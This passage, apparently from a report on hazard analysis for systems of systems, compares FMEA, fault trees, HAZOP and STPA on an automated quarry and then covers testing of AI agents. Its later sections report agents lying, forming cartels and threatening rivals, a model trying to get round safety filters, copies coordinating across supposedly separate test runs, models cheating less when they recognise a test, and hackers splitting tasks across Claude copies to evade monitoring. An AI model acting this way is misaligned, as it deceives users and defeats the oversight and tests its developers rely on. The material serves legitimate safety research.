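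Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a loss back to its causes. Suppose the loss is that a hauler hits a person. This requires both a person on the track and a hauler that does not stop, so the analyst joins these events with an AND gate. The hauler does not stop if it fails to detect the person or if its brakes fail, so an OR gate joins those two failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person strays onto the track in 1 of every 1,000 shifts, that detection fails in 1 of every 100 such encounters, and that the brakes fail in 1 of every 1,000. The chance of the accident in any shift is then about 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.001), or 11 in a million. The tree also helps decide where to spend money, since perfect brakes would lower the figure only to 10 in a million. As with redundant channels, a common cause makes the true figure higher. For example, a cloud of dust might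 bring a worker out to look at the crusher and also blind the haulers' cameras.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team of specialists combines each word from a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", with each quantity or message in the system to identify possible deviations. In a chemical plant, "no" and "flow" give "no flow". In the quarry, "late" and "loader position" mean that a hauler learns too late where the loader is. The team then looks for causes, such as a lost GPS signal, consequences, such as a hauler coming too close, and remedies. Redmond's thesis *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (US Naval Postgraduate School, 2007) notes that HAZOP can take a great deal of time, does not consider several failures at once, and may miss hazards if the team chooses its guide words badly.

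All three methods assume that the analyst knows where the system ends and what it consists of. The quarry's boundary is open, because visitors or a rescue team may drive in, and the machines may have no information about their vehicles. Its configuration also changes as the site gains and loses machines, moves its loading spots and installs new software. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat write in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* that any of these changes may force engineers to revisit the safety arguments. Eight haulers, each under fleet control, under remote control or switched off, already allow 6,561 combinations, although many of them are alike.

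The analyst must also know how each part can fail. A GPS receiver has a fairly short list of failure modes, but nobody can write a complete list for a language-model agent that works out its own steps. One analyst or team also needs access to every design. *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory* (Axelsson, 2020) reports that the owners of constituent systems are often reluctant to share details for commercial reasons. Analysts then have to guess, or wait until the design is harder to change.

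An analysis can take too much effort to finish, even when the drawings are available. Baumgart and colleagues report that the Volvo and Mälardalen team had trouble completing an FMEA of the quarry because the site was too complex and the work too great.

### Why the site falls outside ISO 26262

Safety standards make the boundary problem worse. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it first define an "item", such as the steering or the parking brake, which is a system or combination of systems that carries out all or part of a vehicle-level function. Baumgart and colleagues point out that an item is limited to a single vehicle, so a site with haulers, a loader and a server cannot be one. Earth-moving machines have their own standards, but *A State-based Extension to STPA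 for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, describes the established standards and methods for these machines as focused on single machines with human operators.

Analysing each machine separately can miss hazards that arise from how the machines interact. The wheel loader's driver steers by eye, so a ten-metre error in the GPS position on the screen is only a nuisance. An engineer who analysed the loader alone could reasonably decide that its GPS receiver did not matter for safety. But the haulers use the loader's reported position to keep their distance from it, so the same error could send a hauler into the loader's side. The hauler's maker would not find the fault by examining the hauler, because the faulty receiver is on the loader.

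Rating hazards is another difficulty. Under the functional safety standards, the rating depends partly on whether the people involved could still avoid the accident with the controls they have. For example, a driver can brake if the engine surges. A driverless hauler has nobody on board, so its rating depends on factors outside the vehicle: who is watching from the control room, how many machines they are watching and how quickly the network carries a stop command.

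### Stretching the old methods over the whole site

Analysts can draw the boundary more widely. Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, divided the quarry into eight systems and applied guide words to the messages between them as well as to their parts. They adapted the words so that "more", for instance, could mean that a message goes to more machines than intended or arrives repeatedly. They then used the hazards to build fault trees for three losses: human injury, damage to machines and a failed mission.

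Their worksheets include the late loader position, which an analysis of the loader alone would probably have missed. In another row, the site's server sends one hauler's mission to a different hauler, which may then drive into an area where people are working. The fault tree for human injury includes such communication failures along with blocked cameras, worn-out batteries, bad weather and people in the wrong place. Ul Muram and colleagues conclude that communication is the most vulnerable point, followed by sensors. This ranking is a matter of judgement because the published trees contain no probabilities, and the placement of sensors relies on an earlier study of autonomous vehicles.

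The study shows that HAZOP and fault trees can reveal hazards that cross from one machine to another, but some of its remedies are less convincing. For example, when a person gives a wrong command and a hauler receives the wrong route, the study recommends an efficient networking protocol, which would still deliver the wrong command.

A more basic limit is that the published worksheets describe faults and errors, such as a late message, a dirty lens or a mistaken order. Two cautious cars that each wait for the other to move would be hard to fit into them, because neither car has a fault and no message is late. The fault tree lists "deadlock" only as a failure of the hauler's control software and doesn't show which machines are waiting for which.

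### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed, treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen because a person or a program gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, or does not give one that is needed. Baumgart and colleagues applied the method to the moment when a remote operator takes over a hauler:

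1. They listed the losses to avoid, which were injury or death and damage to equipment. They then listed four hazards: a hauler does not keep a safe distance from people, enters a dangerous area, squeezes somebody standing close by, or cannot slow down and stop properly.
2. They drew the control structure, a diagram of who can command whom. The remote operator sends fleet control a request for a particular hauler, and fleet control grants or rejects it. If it grants the request, it sends the hauler a command called "Approve Checkout", which puts the hauler under remote control. Fleet control can later take the hauler back.
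3. They looked for unsafe control actions. For each command, they considered what would happen if the sender did not give it, gave it when it was not wanted, gave it too early, too late or out of order, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long.
4. They looked for scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action.

The command "Approve Checkout" shows how the third and fourth steps work. If fleet control never sends it, the hauler stays under fleet control, and the analysts saw no hazard. But if fleet control sends it during normal operation, when nobody has asked for the hauler, the hauler switches to remote control although no remote operator is connected. It may then keep moving with nobody in charge, which can lead to any of the four hazards. The analysts suggest a fault in fleet control's software or a transmission error as possible causes. A designer could require the hauler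 to stand still until the remote control has confirmed the connection. Baumgart and colleagues found 15 unsafe control actions in their first brainstorming session, although they had simplified the case.

The results depend on the circumstances the analysts imagine. They judged that a late request for control would at worst frustrate the operator. That is true if the operator only wants to move the hauler to a workshop, but not if people rely on the remote control to prevent a collision. The judgement is probably sound for this quarry, which has a separate emergency stop for that purpose, but a late request could be dangerous at a site without one.

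STPA's main advantage is that it can reveal hazards in which nothing fails. Suppose a remote operator requests control of a loaded hauler that is driving downhill. Fleet control grants the request and the hauler switches to remote control, both as designed. No one is steering the hauler until the operator takes the controls. An FMEA would have no entry for this hazard because no part has failed. An analyst using STPA would consider when the handover command is unsafe to give.

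### Whether STPA suits systems that keep changing

The quarry researchers Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat reported in *Can STPA be used for a System-of-Systems?* (2018) that STPA has certain inadequacies for systems of systems. A year later they argued that it essentially suits static, single systems. The analyst examines one command at a time, and the diagram of who commands whom does not record what state each machine is in. The analyst can therefore miss a hazard created by two commands that are each acceptable alone.

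Baumgart and colleagues gave an example using Petri nets, diagrams in which circles stand for states and markers move from circle to circle when something happens. They drew one net each for the hauler, the remote control and fleet control, connected them and simulated different communication delays. At one point, the simulation got stuck with the hauler in automatic mode and remote mode at once. A real hauler can't be in both, but the result led them to a sequence that could happen. The remote operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. By then fleet control may already have told the hauler to switch to automatic. Several orders to change mode may then be on their way, and the hauler may end up in the wrong mode, depending on how it handles them. Similarly, in the AWS outage, an old plan took effect after a newer one had replaced it.

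The quarry team may have missed the hazard because they stopped early, rather than because of a flaw in the method. Their published fourth step for "Approve Checkout" is one sentence long. Axelsson and Kobetski's *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking* describes the search for causes in much more detail. Analysts trace each command back to the information behind it and forward to its effect, looking for delays, conflicting commands, and controllers with a wrong picture of the machine they control. The hauler's confused handover involves delay and a wrong picture of the hauler's state, so a thorough fourth step could have found it.

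Baumgart and colleagues' own earlier work also supports this defence. In 2018, they proposed a lighter version of STPA, because a control structure drawn from the full set of blueprints had become too complicated to use. The lighter version gives each machine only one box in the diagram. The analysts describe how people actually use the site, which brings in signals that no blueprint contains, such as a manager waving a hand. They also go through the list of signals by hand to see whether any two could change at the same time. This addition to STPA pointed to possible trouble when two actors tried to change the state of one system simultaneously, which is the kind of hazard that the Petri nets later revealed.

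Axelsson and Kobetski adapted the theory behind STPA to systems of systems and tried it on truck platooning. In a platoon, a person drives the first truck and the others follow automatically at a short distance to save fuel. One hazard was that a faulty distance sensor makes a follower accelerate when it is already as close as it should be. Another was that the gap grows too long because the leading truck accelerates faster than a heavier follower can. In the second case, no part fails and neither truck has a problem alone. They proposed ordering the trucks by their ability to accelerate, or letting a slow follower ask the leader to hold back. The loss in this case was wasted fuel, but the same analysis could apply to an accident. They found that the method worked well, but they did not analyse the platoon with another method, so their study cannot show whether it found more hazards than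 another method would have.

Two years later, in his 2020 paper, Axelsson was more critical. He still considers the approach a useful basis but agrees that it does not explain how to model the states of different controllers. It also assumes a fixed control diagram, while the members of a real system of systems join and leave. He writes that analysts can use it to find hazards with several causes, but must largely see the connections themselves. So a weaker form of the quarry researchers' criticism is right. STPA does not prevent analysts from finding hazards that involve combinations and changes of state, but following the procedure does not guarantee that they will find them.

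Leveson and her colleagues discourage analysts from assigning probabilities to hazards, and Axelsson sees good reasons for this. The risks of a new system of systems usually have no precedent, and a small change in one member system can make an old estimate worthless. But an analysis can identify far more hazards than a team has time to address, and Axelsson writes that the choice of which to address first becomes ad hoc without any numbers.

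### Methods made for systems of systems

Some researchers decided to build new methods instead of adapting old ones. Redmond began by sorting emergent hazards into types. The definitions below are his, with examples from a quarry:

- An interface hazard passes through an intended connection, as when the loader sends the haulers a wrong position.
- A proximity hazard passes from one system to another by some other route, as when dust from a crusher blinds a hauler's camera.
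- A resource hazard comes from a shortage or a conflict over something shared, as when too many machines use one radio network.
- A reconfiguration hazard arises while the whole is changing from one state to another, as when a hauler passes from fleet control to the remote operator.
- An interoperability hazard arises when the receiver understands a message differently from the sender, as when one machine measures directions from true north and another from magnetic north.

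The list includes hazards that an analyst who looks only at messages would miss. Redmond developed a method for interface hazards alone and thought the other types would need at least four more methods. In Redmond's method, the analyst describes each system separately, using guide words to record which faulty inputs could cause a loss or a faulty output. A computer program then connects the systems and searches for chains that end in a loss.

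Redmond tried this on the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, and the program found 364 interface hazards among 11 constituent systems. In one, an aircraft carrying a laser weapon reports a target that does not exist, the command centre directs a radar at sea to look for it, and the radar's beam injures people nearby. When he added an imaginary launch detector that could make only one kind of error, the program found 18 more hazards, and he did not have to change any other system's description. This is an advantage when systems join and leave often, since each owner could update its own description and the program could repeat the search.

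The 364 hazards do not show that the method is better than others. Redmond did not try another method on the same data, so nobody knows how many of the 364 a HAZOP team would have found. Many of the hazards were also nearly the same. He simplified the data and inferred it from each system's role, so it may not match how the real equipment behaves.

The search may also stop too early. Redmond combines rough likelihoods, such as "frequent" and "remote", along each chain. He argues that the search can stop after five links on scales where every additional link lowers the likelihood. But in a cascade each step can make the next almost certain, so a long chain may be nearly as likely as its first event. Redmond recognises that a chain could remain "frequent" for ever on other scales, but he treats this as a mathematical anomaly. The overloaded server that received repeated requests suggests that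 it can be a practical problem.

Each chain must also begin with a faulty output. Neither of the two charging programs that destabilised a power line produced a faulty output by its own specification, so this kind of search would have no starting point. The analyst also needs a list of possible messages. Redmond used seven, including "fire" and "target detected", but two language-model agents negotiating in ordinary prose could send each other almost anything.

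Combinations of deviations are also a problem for any method that relies on tables, because there are too many for a team to discuss in meetings. A system with ten inputs and ten guide words has 100 single deviations. Redmond counts 9,000 combinations of two and 720,000 of three, treating different orders as different cases.

Engineers can use simulation to search combinations of deviations. For the quarry, an engineer could write a simple program to imitate each machine and run thousands of simulated shifts. In a given shift, a hauler might report its position late, the loader might take an unusual route, or both. The engineer would then look for the deviations that most often came before a collision. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, used machine learning for this last step and illustrated the approach with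 a military case. Alexander and Kelly later developed it into a full method, SimHAZAN. They concluded from one case study that SimHAZAN had the potential to reveal hazards that are hard to discover with traditional techniques. One case study is weaker evidence for this than a direct comparison would be.

Ul Muram and colleagues object that such simulations produce thousands or millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries, which people struggle to read and understand. Machine learning is meant to help people interpret these logs, but an engineer must still decide whether a pattern reflects the real site or a mistake in the program. A simulation also includes only what its developers thought to include. If they leave out dust, running more simulated shifts will not reveal that a hauler can fail to detect a worker in a dust cloud.

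Another approach is to combine the results of established methods. Ali and Punnekkat's *Composite Hazard Analysis of System of Systems for Mixed-traffic Automation* does this for an underground mine with mixed traffic. An earlier composite method, SafeSoCPS, traces faults from one system to another by linking the hazard analyses of all the constituent systems. SafeSoCPS works only if every owner has made such an analysis and is willing to share it. In a city, a robotaxi company would have to give its analysis to its competitors or to somebody they all trust.

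Mälardalen researchers have also tried a formal vocabulary. Their Hazard Ontology defines eleven concepts, such as "initiating event" and "mishap victim", and fourteen relationships between them. Adach, Ali and colleagues, in *Hazard Analysis on a System of Systems using the Hazard Ontology*, used it to describe three accidents that could happen in an automated quarry:

- A wheel loader that cannot install an update sends outdated data, and a truck runs into it.
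- A truck fails to detect a worker in bad weather.
- A truck loses its wireless connection, and an excavator collides with it.

Adach and colleagues write that they might otherwise have overlooked hazards of this kind. However, they did not compare their method with another, and the HAZOP worksheets of Ul Muram and colleagues already included lost connections and cameras that miss obstacles in poor light. It is also doubtful that all three hazards are emergent. Adach and colleagues class the truck that cannot see a worker as a proximity hazard, but the truck's maker could find this weakness by testing the truck alone in the rain. A shared vocabulary may still help separate owners compare their analyses. The method requires a large amount of data, which Adach and colleagues were developing software to manage.

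### The lack of fair tests

The available evidence is of little help to an engineer choosing between these methods. Kaloudi and Li came closest to a direct comparison in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*. They judged how well four methods that cover both safety and security would deal with a hypothetical drone swarm in which an attacker feeds false data to the sensors. The version of STPA they examined did well on interactions and feedback between parts but could not express uncertainty. Bayesian networks, which calculate the probabilities of causes and effects, could express uncertainty but were weaker on interactions. A variant of FMEA dealt only with incidents in single components and also could not express uncertainty.

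These judgements fit what happened in the quarry, but Kaloudi and Li reached them by reasoning about the methods, not by having teams use each one and counting the hazards they found. They also considered only the simpler kinds of emergence. They left out the most complex category, which, in the classification they used, includes emergence between systems of systems.

Hazard analysis methods are hard to compare properly because measuring what a method misses requires a complete list of a system's hazards. *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* (Rae and Alexander, 2011) points out that there is no deterministic method for producing such a list, and that "hazard" has no universally agreed definition. So when one team lists 15 unsafe control actions and another lists 364 interface hazards, the numbers can't be compared, because one item in the shorter list may cover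 many in the longer one.

Real accidents could be used to partly test these methods. The studies of the quarry, the missile defence system, the platoon and the drone swarm did not check their results against accidents unknown to the analysts. To do so, researchers could give several teams the same description of a system as it was before an accident, have each team use a different method for the same number of hours, and see which teams found what later happened.

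The teams must not know the outcome in advance, as the case of San Francisco's robotaxis shows. A HAZOP team that combined "late" with "confirmation from remote staff" would soon identify the problem of a car waiting at a junction where the traffic lights had lost power. Anyone who had read about the blackout would then immediately think of the queue for remote staff, so identifying that queue would be little evidence that HAZOP works. Researchers would do better to use less famous accidents, or hazard analyses that companies had filed before starting a service.

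## What tests and certification of AI agents leave out

The system card is the closest thing an AI model has to a hazard analysis filed before launch. It is a report in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what it found. Most of the tests are either benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, or red-teaming, in which people or other AI models try to provoke bad behaviour. For example, a red team might have the agent read a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send out passwords.

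Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. It reports tests of whether the model would help people make weapons or run influence campaigns, whether it obeyed hidden instructions, how often it misled users and how well it wrote software. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs, the model tried to get round a safety filter or network restriction, or to reach a service it had no right to use.

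Nearly all of this testing examines one model with one user or on one task. Bisconti and colleagues argue that current safety methods in general assume this setup and leave interactions between models uncontrolled.

### Tests with several agents

In August 2026, Anderson wrote that system cards contained almost no tests of several agents together. The two exceptions he named were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of ability in the Opus 5 card.

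There were a few more results than that. In June, Anthropic had already published a score for Mythos 5 agents working together on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The team scored 93.3, compared with 88.0 for one agent, according to a table in R&D World (2026). In the Opus 5 card, a team of ten copies scored 93.6 per cent, about three points above the best single agent, and worked nearly six times as fast as one agent with a large budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which appeared a few days after Anderson's post, describes teams of five that rebuilt computer programs and reached a given score in half the time a single agent needed.

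These tests measure score, speed and cost. If one agent overwrote another's work but the team still reached the right answer, the score would not show it. The team members were also copies of one model with a common task, unlike agents with different owners. Anderson's statement therefore holds for safety, at least in these cards. Anthropic itself wrote in August that very little is known about how agents behave with other agents in complex real settings.

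In Vending-Bench Arena, which tests agents against rivals, Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened competitors and refused refunds. A test of one agent could have caught the refused refunds but not the cartels, which require more than one agent. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

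Testers may also fail to keep agents apart. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. As a result, a supposedly independent run no longer gave evidence about a single agent acting alone.

### Why a pass does not carry over

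Whoever tests a single agent chooses everything it encounters during the test. After release, the agent will meet others whose instructions and tools the tester has never seen, including some built after the test. Even a test against every agent now in use would soon be out of date. Anthropic, for example, issued a system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, for version 5.1 on 1 September, and for version 5.2 on 9 November, or one version about every eleven weeks. If ten companies each updated their agents at that rate, on separate schedules, the mix of agents in use would change about every eight days.

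The number of possible combinations of agent versions is also very large. If ten agents work together and each could be running any of five versions, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing each for one minute, one after another, would take more than 18 years. Agents do not behave the same way every time, so a careful tester might want 20 runs of each, which would take about 370 years. Repeating the tests in a second situation, such as a power cut or a surge in orders, would double the work.

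Testing is sometimes easier than the full count suggests. If all ten agents do the same job, and only the number running each version matters, there are just 1,001 mixes. Software testers also save work by assuming that most faults involve only two parts. There are 1,125 ways to choose two of the ten agents and a version for each. One run with all ten agents covers 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all.

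Some hazards appear only in larger groups of agents. For example, charging controllers with a gain of 0.3 are stable on one power line until a seventh joins, so a test of two controllers would not reveal the problem. The tester would also need the other companies' agents, or at least good imitations of them.

Even if testers run the right combination of agents, it may behave well for a long time. Suppose that two agents each spend 1 per cent of their time in some unusual state, such as retrying a delayed update, and that harm occurs only when both are in that state. If the states are independent, they coincide 1 time in 10,000. A tester who samples 1,000 moments at random will see each agent in its unusual state about ten times, but has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing both in that state at once. The AWS outage depended on a similar coincidence between a slow program and a fast one.

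An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for the better.

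Agents may behave better when they know they are being tested, and one small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task on which models could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line in its instructions described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, used one environment for the comparison and calls the result very tentative. The problem could be worse in a group test, because artificial counterparties may reveal that it is a test, and one agent that notices could tell the others.

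### The Gradient Institute's proposal

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an organisation to test its own agents together. Reid and colleagues wrote the report for the Gradient Institute a year before their account of how companies use agents. The report starts from six ways a group of agents can fail. They invented the examples in the table.

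| Failure mode | Example | One way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Other agents then order materials, rearrange the factory and book lorries. | Insert the error in an isolated copy of the system and add up the cost. |
| Communication failure | A grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. A publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. | Search the agents' messages for ambiguous terms and count how often an agent asks for clarification. |
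| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new fraud. | Give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and compare the answers. |
| Conformity bias | One agent argues for a social-media campaign, and the others drop better ideas. | Instruct one agent to push a plan and see whether the others assess it. |
| Deficient theory of mind (failure to consider what other agents know or will do) | One agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises the price by 250 per cent. | Have each agent predict what the others will do next, then check. |
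| Mixed motives | A stock agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces because a cash-flow agent has imposed a check on anything above $10,000. | Give the agents contradictory goals. |

Reid and his co-authors recommend four stages of testing, each of which allows more real harm than the one before:

1. In simulation, the actual agents work in an artificial environment. Testers can cut a communication link, add agents or insert a faulty one, and they repeat each run many times.
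2. In an isolated trial, or sandbox, the agents work under realistic constraints but cannot affect anything outside.
3. In a pilot, they do real work on a small scale with extra human supervision.
4. In full deployment, staff monitor for the known failures and keep ways of discovering unknown ones.

If the results of one stage do not fit those of the stage before, the organisation should find out why before going further. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that each stage has limits. Short simulations can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. Giving an agent a new tool or rewording its instructions effectively makes it a different agent, so old results may not apply. The extra supervisors in a pilot may correct problems that will return when they leave.

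Reid and his co-authors suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. For example, a rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 5 would give 10 per cent. This does not help when the simulation finds no failures, which is the most worrying case, because zero times any factor is zero. A statistician would start instead from the highest rate that the runs have not ruled out. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Reid and his co-authors also recommend deliberately trying to cause rare failures, which is sensible but does not give an estimate of the failure rate.

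Researchers have since tried several of these techniques, but not as a test of the plan. The 2026 experiments with groups of agents were mostly simulations. Early that year, Bau Lab (2026) ran six agents with email, a chat service and unrestricted command-line access, while researchers impersonated the agents' owners and planted malicious instructions. After about two weeks, they had recorded ten security weaknesses and six cases in which agents behaved safely. This shows that red-teaming a group of agents finds weaknesses, but the counts are not failure rates.

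Andon Labs uses AI agents to run vending machines, in what resembles a pilot deployment. It reports in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its staff could check almost every conversation with customers but not all the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another. It therefore set other AI agents to monitor them. These monitors can handle the volume, but if they run on a similar model, they may miss the same problems as the agents they monitor.

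No organisation appears to have published an account of taking one group of agents through all four stages, so it is unknown how well the early stages predict the later ones. The proposal also deliberately covers only agents controlled by one organisation. If the agents had several owners, a proper simulation would need every agent's model, instructions and tools, which companies would probably be as reluctant to share as their designs.

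### Hazard analysis of an AI company

Another approach is to analyse the organisation around the agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They based it on public documents from real developers and looked for ways staff could lose the ability to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their three methods revealed different problems.

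Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks whether a written plan makes clear who controls what. It found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published policies. For example, the policies mentioned a power to pause or restrict the agent but not who held it. They didn't identify anyone who could narrow the agent's use, although they named someone who could widen it. They also described access controls and lists of permitted commands but not who keeps them up to date.

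When engineers tried STPA on the quarry, the analysis drew attention to delay. The safety team may be right to shut down an agent but act too late because the warning waited in a queue or the decision needed several approvals.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to find problems that build up from ordinary variation in people's work, without any failure. For example, over several months, managers grant exceptions to the rules, engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code than before. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken control at the same time and for the same reasons. A new model can also weaken control overnight if the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Reviewers can also gradually come to judge an agent's new code by the standard of its earlier code.

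Carlucci and colleagues point out that tests of the model would not have revealed these problems. Their findings are still unconfirmed. For example, a company may have someone in charge of pausing the agent but not have published the name. Many of the scenarios came from language models, and the analysis doesn't show which are likely. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, but an agent might try to. The study involved only one company, so it doesn't show whether the methods would work when agents with different owners interact.

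Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report operating figures regularly to help detect gradual weakening. These figures include the time from an alarm to an intervention and the number of exceptions in force. California and the European Union require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they generally don't require figures like these.

### What the EU AI Act assesses

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, goes further for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply, and systems used in recruitment or credit scoring. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself. Many commercial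 agents, such as those that buy and sell office supplies, are not on the list. Driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law.

The Act does take account of interactions. The provider's technical documents must describe, where applicable, how the system interacts with other AI systems. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such interaction. The provider's assessment of foreseeable misuse must include misuse that results from interaction with other systems. Once the system is on the market, the provider must monitor it and, where relevant, analyze how it interacts with other AI systems.

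Each of these duties falls on one provider and concerns its own system. Suppose the two charging programs on one power line counted as high-risk. Each company could show that its own program is stable. It would need the other company's gain to discover the joint instability, but the conformity assessment gives it no right to demand this from a competitor. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification of its system, but the arrival of a second company on the line modifies neither program, so both assessments could still be valid when the line fails.

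An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

### Whether more reliable agents would be enough

A developer could reply that most group failures begin with one agent doing something wrong, so better agents would prevent them without testing combinations. There is good evidence for part of this. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Better instructions to individual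 agents also prevented most of the failures in the clinic experiment.

Improvements to single agents matter even more when agents work in a chain. If ten agents handle a case in turn and each introduces an error 1 per cent of the time, about 10 per cent of cases end up wrong. Cutting each agent's error rate to 0.1 per cent reduces that share to about 1 per cent. More reliable agents would therefore remove many of the failures that start with a misread chart, an invented fact, a careless message or an agent that exceeds its orders.

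Tests and certification would not help where every agent already does what its maker wants, as with the two charging programs and the two cautious cars. Attackers can exploit the same gap. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other copies, and Anderson reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed as a result. Making the copies more reliable would not have stopped the campaign, because a copy that does a harmless-looking task well is not malfunctioning.

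Shared mistakes are somewhere in between, since more capable models make fewer mistakes but, as Goel and co-authors found, more similar ones.

OpenAI's zero also comes from a single test. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Nobody has measured what share of group failures in real use would be prevented by better agents. The share is probably largest where one company runs a chain of agents that check and build on one another's work, and smallest where separate owners draw on the same road, power line or market, because the outcome there often depends on their total use, which none of them tests.

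## What people can and cannot do in these systems

When tests cannot show that a combination of systems is safe, companies often rely on a person to step in. For example, someone approves an agent's payments, watches a fleet from a control room or sits at the wheel of a self-driving car. Whether this works depends on what the person knows, what they are allowed to do, how much time they have and how much else they are doing.

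### Six roles and what each one needs

Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, take three common terms from European Commission guidelines. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human "in control" oversees the system's wider effects and decides when and how to use it.

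These terms describe how people relate to a single system, but in a system of systems people have at least six roles, often in different organisations. One is the hazard owner, the person or body accountable for controlling a given hazard.

| Role | Information needed | Authority needed | Time needed | Capacity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operator, such as a pilot or safety driver | What the machine is doing and will do next | To override it | Enough to understand the situation before acting | Attention free for this machine |
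| Remote supervisor of many machines | Which machine most needs help, and what surrounds it | To stop, move or withdraw any of them | An answer before waiting becomes dangerous | Enough staff for the worst hour |
| Coordinator of the whole | The state of systems with different owners | To set priorities among them | Warning before one system affects another | Few other duties in an emergency |
| Hazard owner | How often the hazard arises, and which systems contribute | To pay for changes and order them | Weeks or months before each change | Staff to analyse and follow up |
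| Maintainer | Who relies on the part being switched off | To postpone the work | A period when others can manage without the part | People to restore it quickly |
| Bystander or emergency worker | Whom to call, and how to move the machine safely | To move it or have its owner move it | An answer in seconds or minutes | As little as possible, since they have their own work |

Unlike the others, bystanders and emergency workers never agreed to take part. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe a robotaxi that stopped on San Francisco's streetcar tracks in September 2022. The 140 passengers on the streetcar behind it waited seven minutes until a company employee arrived and moved the car. They had no authority over the car and probably did not know whom to call. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities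 such as San Francisco and Austin in effect subsidise the development and operation of automated vehicles, because they deal with the consequences without payment.

One person may also hold several roles at once, or believe that someone else holds them, and both happened in Zurich one night in 2002.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided at almost 35,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. The other was a Tupolev 154 carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The German accident investigators (BFU) found no technical defect in either aircraft (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

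Both aircraft had a collision avoidance device called TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It first warns the crew of nearby traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two devices coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

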